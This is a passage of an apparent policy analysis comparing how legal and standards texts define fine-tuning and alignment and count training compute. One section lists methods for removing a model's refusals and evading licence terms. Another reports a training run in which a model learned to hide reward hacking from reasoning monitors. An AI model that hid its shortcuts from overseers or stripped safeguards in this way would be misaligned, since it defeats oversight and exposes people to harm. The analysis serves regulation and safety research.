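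The word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are themselves material modifications. The law doesn't define "material", so it is unclear whether techniques that are neither, such as merging or quantisation, also count. This hardly affects the compute total, since these techniques use almost no computation. SB 53 also requires a developer to publish information when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but doesn't define that phrase either. That uncertainty has more serious consequences, because it affects whether the developer has to publish.

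The AI Act uses "fine-tuning" without defining it. Recital 97 mentions that developers may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones. Under recital 109, a provider's obligations after "a modification or fine-tuning of a model" should be limited to that change, for example by adding information about new training data to the existing documentation. The wording doesn't settle whether fine-tuning is a kind of modification or something separate, but the consequence for a company is the same either way. The European Commission treats fine-tuning as one kind of modification, which is the natural reading.

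The important boundary in the AI Act is between a modification and a change that doesn't affect the model at all, but the Act doesn't define it. The Act defines "substantial modification" only for AI systems, the products built around models. Pacchiardi and colleagues explain that this definition doesn't carry over to general-purpose models, partly because it depends on a product's intended purpose, which these models don't have. A company that has fine-tuned a model should therefore not use that definition to decide whether it has modified the model.

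In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues define fine-tuning as changing all or some of a model's weights with a training algorithm. The training signal can come from labelled examples, rewards, a teacher model or unlabelled text. Under this definition, a hospital group that continues next-token prediction on its medical records is fine-tuning the model, even though it uses the same procedure as pre-training.

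Distillation fits this definition only in some cases. The study describes it as one way to fine-tune a student model, but lists it separately from fine-tuning when comparing possible measures of change. Both treatments can be right, because distillation is fine-tuning only when the student already works as a model before it learns from the teacher. If the student starts from random numbers, there is no earlier model to fine-tune, and distillation is a way of training a new one.

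Recital 12 of the AI Act mentions "self-learning capabilities" that allow a system to change while in use. The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, has discussed whether this could include a chatbot that adapts its answers over a long conversation. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat such adaptation, like a chatbot's memory, as a change in the model's input, but accept that it may count as adapting the system. Their view matches the ISO/IEC definition of continuous learning, which requires training, not just a longer prompt. A company whose product stores information about its users can rely on this distinction to say that the model has not changed, but the product may still count as adapting.

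### Twelve techniques compared

The table shows how the definitions apply to the main techniques. The AI Act has no column because it defines neither fine-tuning nor the modification of a model. "Doubtful" means that literal and sensible readings lead to different answers, or that the text is too vague to support any answer.

| Technique | ISO/IEC 22989: training | NIST AI 100-2: fine-tuning | NIST AI 800-1: fine-tuning | Commerce proposal: training | Joint Research Centre study | SB 53: counted step |
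|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on one field's text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, if for a task or field | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Yes | Doubtful if the aim is general | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Yes | Doubtful if the aim is general | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
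| Direct preference optimisation | Yes | Doubtful if the aim is general | Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Low-rank adapters in a separate file | Yes | Yes, if for a task or field | Doubtful | Yes | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Unlearning by further training | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Probably | Separate kind of alteration | Fine-tuning or other modification |
| Weight merging | No | No | No | No | Not listed, but changes the weights | Other modification, if material |
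| Quantisation without training | No | No | No | No | Separate kind of alteration | Doubtful |
| Activation steering | No | No | No | No | Model unchanged | Doubtful |
| System prompt | No | No | No | No | Model unchanged | No |
| Filters around the model | No | No | No | No | Not listed | No |

Most of the doubt in the NIST AI 100-2 column comes from the words "specific tasks" and "particular domain". When a developer first turns a raw model into an assistant, it trains the model to follow instructions on every subject. Taken literally, the definition leaves out this training, which is the largest part of what developers call fine-tuning. Unlearning is also doubtful, because it removes knowledge rather than specialising the model.

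Adapters are hard to classify only under NIST AI 800-1, whose definition requires the developer to adjust the trained model's parameters. Adapters do not change those parameters until the developer merges them in. A sensible reader would still count adapters, because their only purpose is to change what the model computes and merging them takes seconds.

Training a filter is training under all the definitions, but it is training of the filter and not of the main model.

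### Size, timing and purpose of fine-tuning

People usually think of fine-tuning as a small, final supervised step that prepares a model for one task. This is still accurate for many companies that adapt someone else's model, but it is out of date for the developers of the largest models, mainly because of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning and related steps on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, according to its own figures. Training the underlying model, V3, took about 2.8 million GPU hours, so the extra training added roughly 5%. In December 2025, the company reported that post-training for a later model, V3.2, used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run the model's reinforcement learning at pre-training scale.

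These numbers come from two companies and measure different things, and neither chip hours nor cost is a measure of FLOP. Chips usually complete fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they train on it, so the share of operations was probably somewhat lower than the share of chip time. xAI's description is too vague to convert into a percentage. Most developers publish no figures, so there is no reliable typical share. Even the few available disclosures range from about a twentieth of pre-training to an amount the developer considers comparable with it.

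The length of the model's attempts explains much of this range. Suppose the developer of the example model collects a million problems and has the model attempt each one 64 times, with 5,000 tokens per attempt. That makes 3.2 × 10^11 tokens. Generating them takes 2 × P operations per token and training on them takes 6 × P, so the total is

8 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^11 = 2.56 × 10^23 FLOP.

This is 2.8% of the example model's pre-training compute. If the model reasons for 50,000 tokens per attempt, the total rises to 2.56 × 10^24 FLOP, or 28%, excluding the extra computation that long texts require. Adding pre-training brings the total to 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the AI Act's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Pre-training alone does not reach that threshold. Supervised fine-tuning on a billion tokens, at 6 × 10^20 FLOP, would make almost no difference. If a legal text's definition of "fine-tuning"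 covered only the supervised kind, counting fine-tuning compute would therefore miss nearly all of the computation after pre-training.

Safety training doesn't always come late either. The first safeguard in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's list is filtering the training data, for example by leaving out biological sequence data. In August 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute tested filtering by pre-training models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material useful for biological weapons. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, over ten times more than models whose safeguards came only from post-training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

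In April 2025, a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University rewrote harmful web text into safer versions and mixed examples of refusals into the pre-training data. On standard safety tests, attacks on the resulting model succeeded 8.4% of the time, compared with 38.8% without these measures.

No definition of fine-tuning covers this work, because all of them require an existing model. Filtering is a choice of data, not a training step. Developers still have the same duties under these texts, since none of the texts applies only to safety measures added late. But a developer that documents its safeguards by reviewing its fine-tuning runs would leave out some that are harder to remove than the ones it lists.

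### When the classification changes a duty

SB 53 counts both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and the AI Act's threshold refers to all the computation used for training, so a developer can't lower its total under either law by classifying reinforcement learning as fine-tuning or as something else. Whether fine-tuning is "often supervised" doesn't affect anyone's duties either.

The classification matters much more when a change involves no training. Suppose a company downloads the example model and wants to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. It could fine-tune the model on a few thousand examples of compliant answers. It could average the model's weights with those of a copy that someone else has already trained not to refuse. It could find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to refusing and subtract it while the model runs. Or it could use that direction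 to edit the weights with simple arithmetic, which has a similar effect but is permanent.

The resulting models may behave much the same, but only the first method is training or fine-tuning under the ISO/IEC and NIST definitions. If the model's licence forbids "fine-tuning to remove safeguards", the company could use any of the other three and argue that it has complied. A ban on changing the weights would cover every method except steering. To prevent all four methods, a developer has to forbid the result, for example by prohibiting any change that reduces the model's refusals, including changes to the software that runs it.

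Merging is also the extreme case for rules that measure a change by its compute, because it uses so little. Averaging the example model with another takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies this model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten trillion times as much. So the company doesn't take on a provider's duties just because the merge is classified as a modification.

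The difference between weights and software also affects a reporting duty in California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include cases where someone steals a frontier model's weights, or accesses or modifies them without authorisation, and death or injury results. The law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine the model's output.

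Suppose an engineer who is allowed to use the weights secretly adds a steering vector to the software that runs a frontier model, and someone dies as a result. This part of the definition probably doesn't apply, because the access was authorised and the weights are unchanged. If the engineer had made the equivalent change in the weights file, it would apply. The developer might still have to report the death as a loss of control over the model, but "loss of control" is a strained description of a model doing what an employee made it do. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident, so a smaller accident could go unreported.

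## What the texts mean by alignment

Official texts define alignment even less often than fine-tuning, though several regulate parts of it under other names. Developers use the word for most of what they do to shape a model's behaviour, from teaching it to follow instructions to stopping it from cheating on tasks. A supplier that promises an "aligned" model could therefore mean any of several things, and the official definitions do little to narrow them down.

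### How researchers use the word

Researchers disagree about what a model should be aligned with. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Such a model may still make mistakes, and it would help a user who wanted to poison someone. Other researchers want models to act on broader human values, which would lead a model to refuse to help that user. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, identified further possible targets in 2020, including a person's literal instructions and their long-term interests.

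"Alignment" can mean either the work done on a model or how the model behaves, and the work doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as intended.

Alignment involves more than refusing harmful requests, though many people equate the two. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still lie about whether its code works. Developers test the two separately. Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models (May 2025), which describes the tests it ran before release, covers how the models handle usage policy violations separately from its alignment assessment. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), covers misuse safeguards in one part and includes its alignment assessment in another part, on loss of control.

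Google and Anthropic differ on what alignment covers. Google's alignment assessment includes "specification gaming", in which a model follows the literal wording of a task but defeats its purpose. Anthropic listed its tests for "reward hacking", which is much the same behaviour, separately from its alignment assessment.

### The ISO/IEC draft

Of these texts, only the draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 gives a general definition of alignment. It defines alignment as "the endeavour of ensuring that AI system use and outcomes are aligned" with human values and expectations and with "human-centric objectives". Safety alignment is the subset of this work that implements safeguards "within the AI system and its use".

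The definition describes AI alignment as an endeavour, so a company that tries and fails has still done AI alignment in this sense. The definition is also circular, because it uses "aligned" to explain "alignment". It combines values, expectations and objectives without setting an order of priority for when they conflict, as they do when a user expects an answer that most people think the model should withhold.

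The two sentences would go at the end of clause 5.18, which discusses the societal impact of AI, rather than among the numbered terms in clause 3, where the draft puts "foundation model" and "token". The draft therefore describes alignment but doesn't give it a numbered entry, which is what other standards normally cite when they borrow a definition.

### The European texts

Recital 110 of the AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the dangers that could make a general-purpose model a systemic risk. Here alignment is a property of the model, its target is what people intend, and the concern is that people could lose control of the model. The recital mentions the potential to remove guardrails as a separate factor, so it doesn't treat alignment and safeguards as the same thing.

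The word also appears in Annex XI, which lists the technical documentation that providers must keep. For a model with systemic risk, this includes, where applicable, a detailed description of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here is something the provider does to the model, so the Act uses the word in both senses without defining either.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to researchers' usage of "alignment". Its chapter on safety and security separates a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). It lists misalignment with human intent and misalignment with human values, for instance disregard for fundamental rights, as separate propensities. Others include hallucination, discriminatory bias, and harmful resistance to having the model's goals changed. Companies that sign the Code agree to treat all of these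 as possible sources of systemic risk.

The Code also lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safety measure and fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests as another. Signatories must give the AI Office a description of how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The Office can then compare the model's actual behaviour with this description.

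### NIST and California

NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, is organised around safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute limits it to deliberate misuse by people, and a footnote excludes accidental harms to public safety. The guidance therefore does not cover a model that pursues the wrong goal without anyone intending it to. A model can still count as a dual-use foundation model because it might deceive its overseers, but the guidance offers its developer advice mainly about stopping malicious users.

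SB 53 doesn't use the word alignment, but it covers some of the consequences of misalignment. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a frontier model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must report loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. They don't have to report deception during a test designed to provoke it, so a poor result in an alignment test isn't reportable by itself.

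### Executive Order 14319

The most detailed US rules on model behaviour apply to what the federal government buys. They come from Executive Order 14319, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for large language models:

- **Truth-seeking:** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
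- **Ideological neutrality:** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

Developers would call training for truthfulness and even-handedness part of alignment, though the order doesn't use the word. The order leaves out most other parts of alignment, so a model could satisfy both principles and still help with a cyberattack or resist being shut down.

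The order applies its principles both to how a model is developed and to the model itself. Agencies may buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles, which suggests a rule about development, but most of the wording describes outputs, and contracts must require the model itself to comply. The difference could matter if a model picked up a partisan slant from web text. Its developer would not have intentionally encoded the slant, but the model might still fail the neutrality requirement.

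Vendors can meet the second principle's transparency requirement fairly easily by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. A vendor that wants its model to take a political position can therefore improve its chances of complying by publishing the instruction that produces that position. The truth-seeking principle can't be met through disclosure.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then issued guidance for agencies in a memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum omits the words "such as DEI" from its version of the second principle. It took effect on 11 December 2025 and lapses after two years unless OMB extends it. National security systems are exempt, although OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

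Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documents such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. They may also ask for details such as the results of bias tests, any fine-tuning or filters a reseller added, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. If the developer of the example model had altered it to satisfy the EU AI Act, the developer might have to disclose this in a US bid.

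If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and under the order the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. OMB also tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as "material to eligibility and payment". Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false statements about a material requirement can owe three times the government's losses.

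The requirements don't extend to models acquired under a free, open-source licence, though agencies should still check these models before using them. The exception clearly covers an agency that downloads the example model for free. It is less clear whether it covers an agency that pays a company to host the same weights, since that agency is paying for a service even though the model is free. That agency would be safer including the contract terms.

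Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that the memorandum doesn't require independent testing, so vendors may evaluate themselves. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and before using any option to extend them, so Hickok's claim that the memorandum gives these contracts a "free pass" goes a little too far. But a long contract without such an option could run to its end unchanged. Hickok's example is xAI. Federal agencies kept using its Grok model after civil society organisations, including Hickok's own, complained that it was neither objective nor neutral.

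The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has since written its own AI contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of a revised draft, including its use of the unbiased AI principles (Will 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The agency issued the clause on 1 October 2026 after incorporating some of the public comments (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*), and it took effect on 19 October (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Vendors should check the issued clause because the terms they saw in the summer may have changed.

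| Text | Relevant term | What the model should match | Activity or property | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC draft | AI alignment; safety alignment | Human values, expectations and objectives | Activity | None while in draft |
| AI Act, recital 110 | Alignment with human intent | Intentions | Property | Guides interpretation only |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Alignment | Not specified | Activity | Binding on providers of models with systemic risk |
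| Code of Practice | Misalignment with human intent; with human values | Intentions and values, listed separately | Property | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Safeguards | No target; aims to prevent deliberate misuse | Both | Voluntary draft |
| SB 53 | Loss of control; evading control; deceptive techniques | Control by the developer or user | Property | Binding on frontier developers |
| Executive Order 14319 | Unbiased AI Principles | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality | Both | Binding on agencies; reaches vendors through contracts |

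### When alignment training makes a model look better than it is

If a definition describes alignment as an endeavour, readers may take the procedure as proof of the result. An example in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon shows why they shouldn't. It concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut its developer didn't intend, such as writing code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. Models that reason at length often mention such a shortcut in their written reasoning before they take it, which gives the developer a chance to notice.

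Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

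If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks increased about fourfold (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1). Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the training was working.

In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the grading process, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, which might have risen during training anyway. The run was also small, so the percentages may not hold for a large production model.

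Other evidence suggests caution about relying on written reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

Under the ISO/IEC draft, the flawed run would count as AI alignment, because its purpose was to make the model's behaviour match what its developers wanted. A supplier could truthfully report that it had carried out alignment as the draft defines it, even if the model had learned to hide its shortcuts. The minimum disclosures for US federal purchases have a similar weakness. A vendor can supply a policy, a model card and a feedback address without giving the agency any bias test results, because the guidance makes disclosing those results optional.

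### Filters and trained behaviour

The ISO/IEC draft defines safety alignment broadly enough to include a filter, since a filter is a safeguard within the AI system. Engineers usually use the phrase more narrowly, to mean training that makes the model itself refuse harmful requests. OMB similarly includes system prompts and safety filters in its list of "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", although neither involves training the model.

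The difference appears when the weights leave the developer's servers. Suppose the developer trains the example model to follow instructions but not to refuse anything, and places a filter in front of it that stops 990 of every 1,000 dangerous requests. A second version has no filter, but the developer has trained it to refuse 950 of every 1,000.

| Version | Dangerous requests answered on the developer's service | Answered by the downloaded weights |
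|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 10 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Trained refusals only | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000, until someone removes the refusals |

Both versions have had "safety alignment" in the draft's sense, and the filtered one does better in a test of the service. That test would badly mislead a buyer that plans to run the weights itself, so such a buyer should ask for results from the weights alone.

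Trained refusals can also fail. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes safeguards in general as "often underdeveloped and brittle", and gives the example of a model that is trained to decline harmful requests but complies when the user rewords them or adds text to the prompt. Developers have good reason to use both methods but should report them separately.

### Alignment in the weights and alignment in use

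The ISO/IEC definition refers to the "use and outcomes" of a system. For a modern language model, this leaves out the weights, where much of the alignment is. A tendency to flatter users or conceal mistakes usually comes from training, is stored in the weights, and can appear in every product that runs on them. A hospital and a law firm that license the example model would both get the tendency, however carefully each writes its rules for staff.

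Researchers are still working out how training produces such traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, including a misaligned one, more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, notes that the discussion currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments. Developers can therefore rarely tell from the training recipe alone which tendencies a model will have, and must test for them.

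A likely defence of ISO/IEC 22989 is that its vocabulary has to cover all AI systems, including those that follow hand-written rules and have no trained weights, such as a program that calculates benefit payments. Outcomes also depend on how people use a system. A truthful model can do harm if a hospital uses it for a decision it was never tested on.

This is a good reason not to mention weights or training in the definition, but it doesn't explain why alignment has to be defined as an endeavour. The drafters could define it as the degree to which a system's behaviour matches stated human intentions or values. That definition would work for a benefits calculator as well as for a language model. They could add a note that in machine-learning systems, much of this behaviour depends on training. The draft already has a similar note under "foundation model".

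### Whether any legal duty depends on the word

One binding duty in these texts uses the word "alignment". Annex XI of the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to describe its alignment work in the technical documentation and give that documentation to the AI Office on request. The developer of the example model would probably have to provide this description if long reinforcement learning took the model's total compute above the threshold for systemic risk.

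However, the duty doesn't depend on exactly what alignment means. A developer that called its refusal training "safety tuning" and not alignment would still have to describe it, because the same item covers fine-tuning and other adaptations. A developer that used only filters could say that it had not adapted the model at all. It would then have less to write under this item, but it would still have to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55.

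The other duties use different terms. Those in SB 53 depend on loss of control, deception and harm. US agencies must hold vendors to the unbiased AI principles. When OMB refers to the "alignment" of open-source models with those principles, it means conformity. So a company can't currently escape a duty in any of these texts by adopting a convenient definition of alignment.

The risk is greater for private contracts, particularly if the ISO/IEC amendment is published as now worded and buyers begin to cite it. A hospital that required "AI alignment in accordance with ISO/IEC 22989" would be paying for an attempt at alignment, whether or not it succeeded. It would do better to name the behaviour it wants, such as admitting when a patient's record is incomplete, and to specify a test, a pass mark and whether the supplier must test the weights alone or the finished product.

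## Counting the compute that the thresholds refer to

Few duties depend on the word "alignment", but the computation used for alignment training can push a model over a threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 covers foundation models above 10^26 operations. A developer close to either figure needs to know which operations count. Pre-training always does. It is harder to decide whether to include the compute used when a model generates text for its own training, when other models score or teach it, and when experiments fail.

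### Alignment training and recital 111

Article 51(2) of the AI Act refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training. Under Recital 111, this includes the computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

Training a model to refuse requests for nerve-agent recipes counts toward the total because it updates the model's parameters. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities and, in particular, any that directly contributes to parameter updates. Unlearning counts for the same reason, even though its purpose is to remove a capability. A developer could argue that refusal training doesn't count because it isn't meant to enhance any capability, but the argument is weak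 because the article covers all training and the recital gives only examples of what the total includes.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, also advises against exempting safety training, since such training is often hard to separate from capability training and can itself make a model more capable. For example, one reinforcement learning run may reward a model both for solving a problem and for being honest about how it did so, and there is no sensible way to divide the operations between the two aims.

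Pistillo and Villalobos disagree in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), at least for the United States. They think a threshold shouldn't include the compute used to align a model with human preferences, partly because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute and is too common for regulators to track. The disagreement hardly matters for supervised refusal training, which uses very little compute, but it matters much more for large reinforcement learning runs.

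The Commission expects providers to monitor their compute throughout a model's lifecycle, including their own later updates, although the recital's words "prior to deployment" might seem to exclude training after release. If the developer released the example model and then added 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the update would take the model over the threshold.

### The Commission's two measures

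An annex to the guidelines defines "training compute" in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For a model with systemic risk, and for deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it means the cumulative compute used to train the model. Both definitions are in paragraph 118, although earlier cross-references in the guidelines cite paragraphs 115 and 116.

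These rules appear not to have changed in 2026. In May the European Commission still listed the text of 18 July 2025 on its website. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, and mentions new deadlines and a ban on "nudifier" apps but no change to how providers count compute. The law firm gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, both of which seem to be mistakes.

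The 10^23 test for general-purpose models uses the narrower measure, and the 10^25 threshold uses the cumulative one. A developer can't be sure which measure applies until it has calculated the cumulative total, so a developer near 10^25 should do that first.

Training the distilled student described earlier takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, and its teacher's calculations take another 4 × 10^23. Erben and colleagues treat such teacher calculations as contributing directly to parameter updates. On that reading, the student's total is 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which meets the compute part of the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. The provider could reply that the teacher only supplies a target and that the student's own calculations do the updating, and the guidelines don't settle the point.

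For the cumulative total, the annex gives examples of what to include and what a provider may leave out.

| Computation | Included in the cumulative total? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's parameters | Yes | It contributes to the model's capabilities |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The developer needed all the samples to select the best |
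| Training weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes | None stated |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | No | They only diagnose the model |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | No | They help only through lessons that people learn |
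| Training a parent model used in distillation | No | None stated |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None stated |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | None stated |

Developers must count the compute used to generate samples they later discard. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

The rule on merged weights can produce a compute total that overstates the merged model's capabilities. If a company averages two fine-tuned versions of the example model, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared pre-training once and adding the compute for each fine-tuning, which keeps the total close to 9 × 10^24 FLOP. But if the company merged two models that had each been pre-trained separately with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, even if the merged model were no better than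 either original. Erben and colleagues note that merging separately trained models doesn't increase capabilities in proportion to their combined compute. When a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model from existing models, they suggest counting only the largest. The Commission's annex doesn't limit the count in this way.

The exclusion for reward models covers only their training. Running a reward model to score answers helps improve the main model, so that compute probably counts under the Commission's general rule. Erben and colleagues would include it. A reward model with 10 billion parameters would use 10^23 FLOP to score 5 trillion tokens.

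### A reinforcement learning run near the threshold

Suppose the developer of the example model has it attempt problems until it has generated 5 trillion tokens, then trains it on the most useful tenth. Generating the attempts takes

2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^24 FLOP,

and updating the model on 0.5 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^11 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

Including pre-training, the total is 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP without generation and 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP with it, so the model crosses the 10^25 threshold only if generation counts.

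The Commission's annex counts the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. It has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but the attempts are synthetic data that the public can't access, and the developer must include the discarded ones. Erben and colleagues reach the same result by asking whether a computation produces training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and only 10^11 to train on the result, so leaving out the search would omit more than 99% of the compute.

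Two proposals for ignoring small amounts of compute would have given a different answer. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that the United States should count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this figure on the Chinchilla study, in which 14.4% more compute reduced a model's loss by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers could distinguish from random variation. By coincidence, the reinforcement learning run above also used 14.4% as much compute as pre-training, so none of it would count.

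The proposal would spare thousands of small developers from keeping records, but it relies on data about pre-training. Reinforcement learning can improve particular abilities far more than the same amount of extra pre-training, as Erben and colleagues observe about the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. They nevertheless suggested letting providers omit operations that together make up less than 20% of the total from their detailed records, unless the regulator asks for them. The example model's run makes up 13% of the total. The Commission adopted neither a 15% nor a 20% minimum.

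Providers may use any method to estimate their compute, as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30% of the figure they report. They must also document their assumptions. One method counts operations from the model's design, as in C = 6PD. Another multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. When Erben and colleagues compared these two methods for 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean.

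For a true total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, any reported figure from about 7.9 × 10^24 to 1.47 × 10^25 would be within the margin. An honest developer could therefore estimate that its model was below the threshold when it was slightly above. But a developer whose best estimate is 1.03 × 10^25 can't subtract 30% and report the lower number. A large error would also be harder to defend after the run, when the developer has complete records, than before it.

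### California and Executive Order 14110

SB 53's much shorter counting rule, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, adds "computing for the original training run" to the computing for later changes, including reinforcement learning. Computing for reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating the attempts the model learns from, since the training can't happen without them. Counting them makes no difference for the example model, which used about a tenth of the compute in California's threshold. It would matter for a model that had used 9.5 × 10^25 operations before reinforcement learning.

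California's rule doesn't mention synthetic data, reward models, distillation or a margin of error. A developer that generates synthetic text months before pre-training could argue that the compute it used to do so wasn't for the training run. Under the EU's rules, it would have to count that compute if it kept the text private.

California's rule counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations. The Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their floating-point precision, but this doesn't clearly cover integers. A developer that used integer arithmetic for part of its training could therefore try to leave that part out of its count under the AI Act. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations actually performed for designs that replace ordinary multiplication with simpler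 operations. They suggest that the 6 in C = 6PD could fall to 0.16 for one such design, but they calculated this from energy use rather than a count of operations.

Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations but had no rule for counting them. As Pistillo and Villalobos point out, a developer could have stopped just below the threshold, continued training under the name of fine-tuning and argued that the two amounts were separate. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, counted large amounts of fine-tuning only if the original model was already above the threshold. SB 53 avoids both problems by adding the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training.

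### Distilling from a larger parent

The Commission's exclusion for parent models is the most obvious gap in its rules. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model with 500 billion parameters. It then uses the parent to generate 0.5 trillion tokens of answers and fine-tunes the example model on them.

| Computation | FLOP | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 5 × 10^25 | No |
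| Pre-training the example model | 9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the parent's answers | 5 × 10^23 | Yes, if the answers stay private |
| Training the example model on them | 3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Cumulative total for the example model | 9.8 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |

The gap would be smaller if the parent's outputs were used for more of the training. Computing the parent's probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens of the example model's pre-training data would take 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the threshold. A developer that distils from another company's model may not know its size, so it may have to guess this part of the total.

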